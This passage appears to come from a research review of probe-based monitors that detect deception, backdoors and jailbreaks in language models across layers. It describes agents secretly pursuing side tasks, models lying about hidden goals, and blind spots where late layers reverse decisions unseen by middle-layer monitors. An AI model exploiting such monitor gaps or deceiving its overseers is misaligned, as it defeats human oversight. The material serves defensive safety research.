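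Changing the training data affected the probes' performance much more than changing the layer did. Probes trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on did at least as well at 66% of depth as at 20%, so the deeper layer still contained the information. But these probes may have relied on quirks of each dataset, so their scores are an optimistic upper limit on what a monitor could achieve.

When Moustafa and colleagues probed the reply itself instead of the follow-up question, the better layer depended on the dataset. At the deeper layer, a logistic probe's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on the model's falsehoods about itself, but fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. They suggest that deeper layers may wash out features that the probe relies on. Given the results in the table, it seems more likely that those features mean something different at that depth, or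 for that kind of lie.

Across the 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, much more than the choice of layer. This share depends on which prompts and layers the researchers tried, so layer choice may still matter.

Depth seems to have affected detection in Qwen2.5-72B, one of Al Zami and colleagues' models. The role-play direction transferred no better than chance until 71% of depth, then reached an average AUROC of 0.85 at a deeper layer. They searched for that layer after seeing the results, so the figure may be too high. But a monitor halfway through the model would have missed a signal that the same method could detect in a later layer.

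### Why developers often choose a middle layer

Middle layers often give better features than the last one, even for tasks unrelated to safety. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on text-embedding tasks, which test how well a model's activations represent the meaning of a text. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Layer by Layer* suggests that these layers have discarded low-level noise but have not yet compressed away too much of the content.

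This also fits what the J-lens shows in Claude, a move from abstract content to the next token. Google's Gemini probes also read a middle layer, but they test for requests for help with cyberattacks, so a late change from refusal to compliance wouldn't make their readings wrong.

Kramár and colleagues at Google sent the roughly 8% of prompts on which a probe was unsure to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, but their methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the monitor.

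### Reading many layers at once

A monitor doesn't have to use only one layer. For an 80-layer model, a linear probe on every layer computes

score = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w₈₀ · h₈₀ + b

where h₁ to h₈₀ are the residual-stream vectors at one token, and w₁ to w₈₀ and b are what the probe learns. This score is available only at the end of the pass, but that is still before the system has to release the next token.

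Anthropic uses such a probe in a system that protects Claude from jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the probe read all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

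Probing every layer takes little computation, so saving computation is a weak reason to read only one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate monitor needs about 8 billion. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a language-model classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%.

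The improvement may not come from the late layers, because a probe on all layers also has more weights to train and can average out errors that differ between layers. To isolate the late layers' contribution, the researchers would have to compare the all-layer probe with one that reads the same number of layers from the lower part of the model.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested probes for harmful prompts on nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.933 for the last layer, 0.941 for the best single layer and 0.955 for the paper's all-layer probe. The differences matter more at a usable threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the all-layer probe caught 7.9 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the probe on the best single layer.

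Adding layers helps only if the monitor combines them well. A simpler all-layer probe in the same study, which used only the difference between the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt at each layer, had an AUROC of 0.911, lower than the last layer alone. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) found much the same in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, where they combined every token and layer of a small Llama model to detect toxic prompts. They measured F1, which balances the share of toxic prompts caught against the share of alarms that are correct. Simple pooling scored 73.5, worse than a classifier that used only the logits, at 77.8. A probe that learned which tokens and layers to emphasise scored 84.5.

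### Asking the model about its reply

Multi-layer probes also work on more realistic kinds of deception when they have enough varied training data. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing statements the model should have known were false. Their probes read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

One test was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an ordinary job while secretly working on a second task. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language-model monitor that could read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

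The study compared two kinds of probe that combine the layers' activations with two that score each layer separately and average the results. All four did about equally well on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 the combined probes had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for the others. This suggests that relations between layers sometimes contain useful information. The study doesn't show how much any one depth contributes.

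After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and inserted an answer. This partly solves the problem of late decisions, because by then the model has processed its choice again, as text, through all its layers. But the monitor can only respond after the model has chosen the action, so the system has to hold back anything irreversible until the check finishes.

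In another test, two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. The probe did less well on some other trained-in goals. For a model trained to do badly at mathematics, the AUROC was only 63%, although Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal.

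### Detecting unusual changes between layers

Most of the probes described so far learned from labelled examples of lies or harmful prompts. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, instead look for unusual changes between layers. At the last token of the prompt, they take what each layer adds to the residual stream, F_ℓ, and compare it with what the layer adds on 200 ordinary prompts:

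anomaly at layer ℓ = ‖(F_ℓ − mean_ℓ) / spread_ℓ‖

Each dimension of the vector has its own mean and spread. The detector combines the anomalies from all layers into one score and blocks the prompt if that score is too high.

The largest anomalies appeared at different depths for different attacks. They were mainly in early layers for jailbreaks and in middle layers for prompt injections. For backdoors, they were in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B but in the late layers of Gemma-2-9B and the Qwen2.5 models. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it is a good reason not to rely on one layer if a monitor has to catch all three attacks.

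The late backdoor signal may be compatible with Anthropic's finding that a backdoor was clearest in the middle layers. Anthropic measured how well each layer's activations separated the two kinds of prompt, while this detector measures how unusual each layer's contribution is. A model could represent the backdoor behaviour in the middle layers and still make its most unusual changes later, when it turns that representation into words.

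The detector missed fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. But it also blocked 12% to 16% of harmless prompts, which would be too many for most products.

Sim and Park found that movement between layers added little to the AUROC of their probe for harmful prompts. This may be compatible with the other detector's result, since they trained their probe on labelled harmful prompts, while the other detector had no examples of attacks. Unusual movement may be most useful when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

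### Warning signs that fade before the output

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a small probe at every layer to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Probes at intermediate layers did this with up to 99% accuracy, even when the model went on to comply. The researchers attribute many successful jailbreaks to a gap between recognition and enforcement, in which later layers weaken or override a warning that the model has already computed.

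One monitor combines a few layers that provide different information. It missed about half as many harmful prompts as the models failed to refuse, and its accuracy stayed above 94% under attacks designed to evade detection. A middle-layer warning can therefore be useful even when the model doesn't act on it.

The evidence for overriding is weaker, because the probes learned to detect whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the model was going to refuse. As with the fine-tuned Llama, the models may have represented the prompts as harmful without coming close to refusing.

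### What remains in the logits

If information fades towards the output, a monitor there may have little to work with. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured how much is left. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained probes to recover details of the picture from the residual stream, from tuned-lens predictions across the layers, and from the highest final logits.

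The residual stream contained almost everything about the picture, including the colours and number of objects that the question didn't mention. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly revealed things that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. With more logits, a probe could also recover properties of the object that the question didn't ask about, such as its size and material.

A set of top logits revealed about as much about the object as a tuned-lens record of similar size, but generally less about the background. The final step therefore discards some information but keeps more than the one-word answer shows. The study doesn't show at which layer the missing information is lost, because the researchers used whichever layer of the residual stream gave the best result for each property.

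Logits can also contain signs of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models with trained-in goals whether they had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, about the same as the 90.8% for one of their best probes, which used activations from six layers.

### The missing test

None of these studies measures recall on cases in which the late layers changed the decision. A middle-layer monitor could miss every such case and still have good overall results. Suppose a test includes 1,000 deceptive replies, and in 20 of them the late layers reversed an honest decision. A middle-layer probe that caught 970 of the other 980 and none of those 20 would still have 97% recall. Before relying on such a monitor, it is worth checking for newer work that measures recall on these cases.

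To measure this, researchers need to find the reversals by some means other than the probe they are testing. A late change in the logit lens output isn't enough to establish a reversal, because the lens may have decoded the earlier layer incorrectly. They also need to give the probes at each depth the same training data and false-alarm rate, so that poor transfer isn't mistaken for an effect of depth.

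Researchers could test how well monitors catch late changes in behaviour by freezing layers 1 to 60 of an 80-layer model and training only the last 20 to change an honest answer into a lie on certain prompts. Layer 60's activations on those prompts would be the same as before the training, so an existing probe there would give the same score even though the answer had changed. A new probe at layer 60 might learn to recognise the prompts that trigger the lie, and a monitor that reread the reply might catch the lie. Testing both on prompts that neither had trained on would show what share of the lies missed by the existing probe each one catches.
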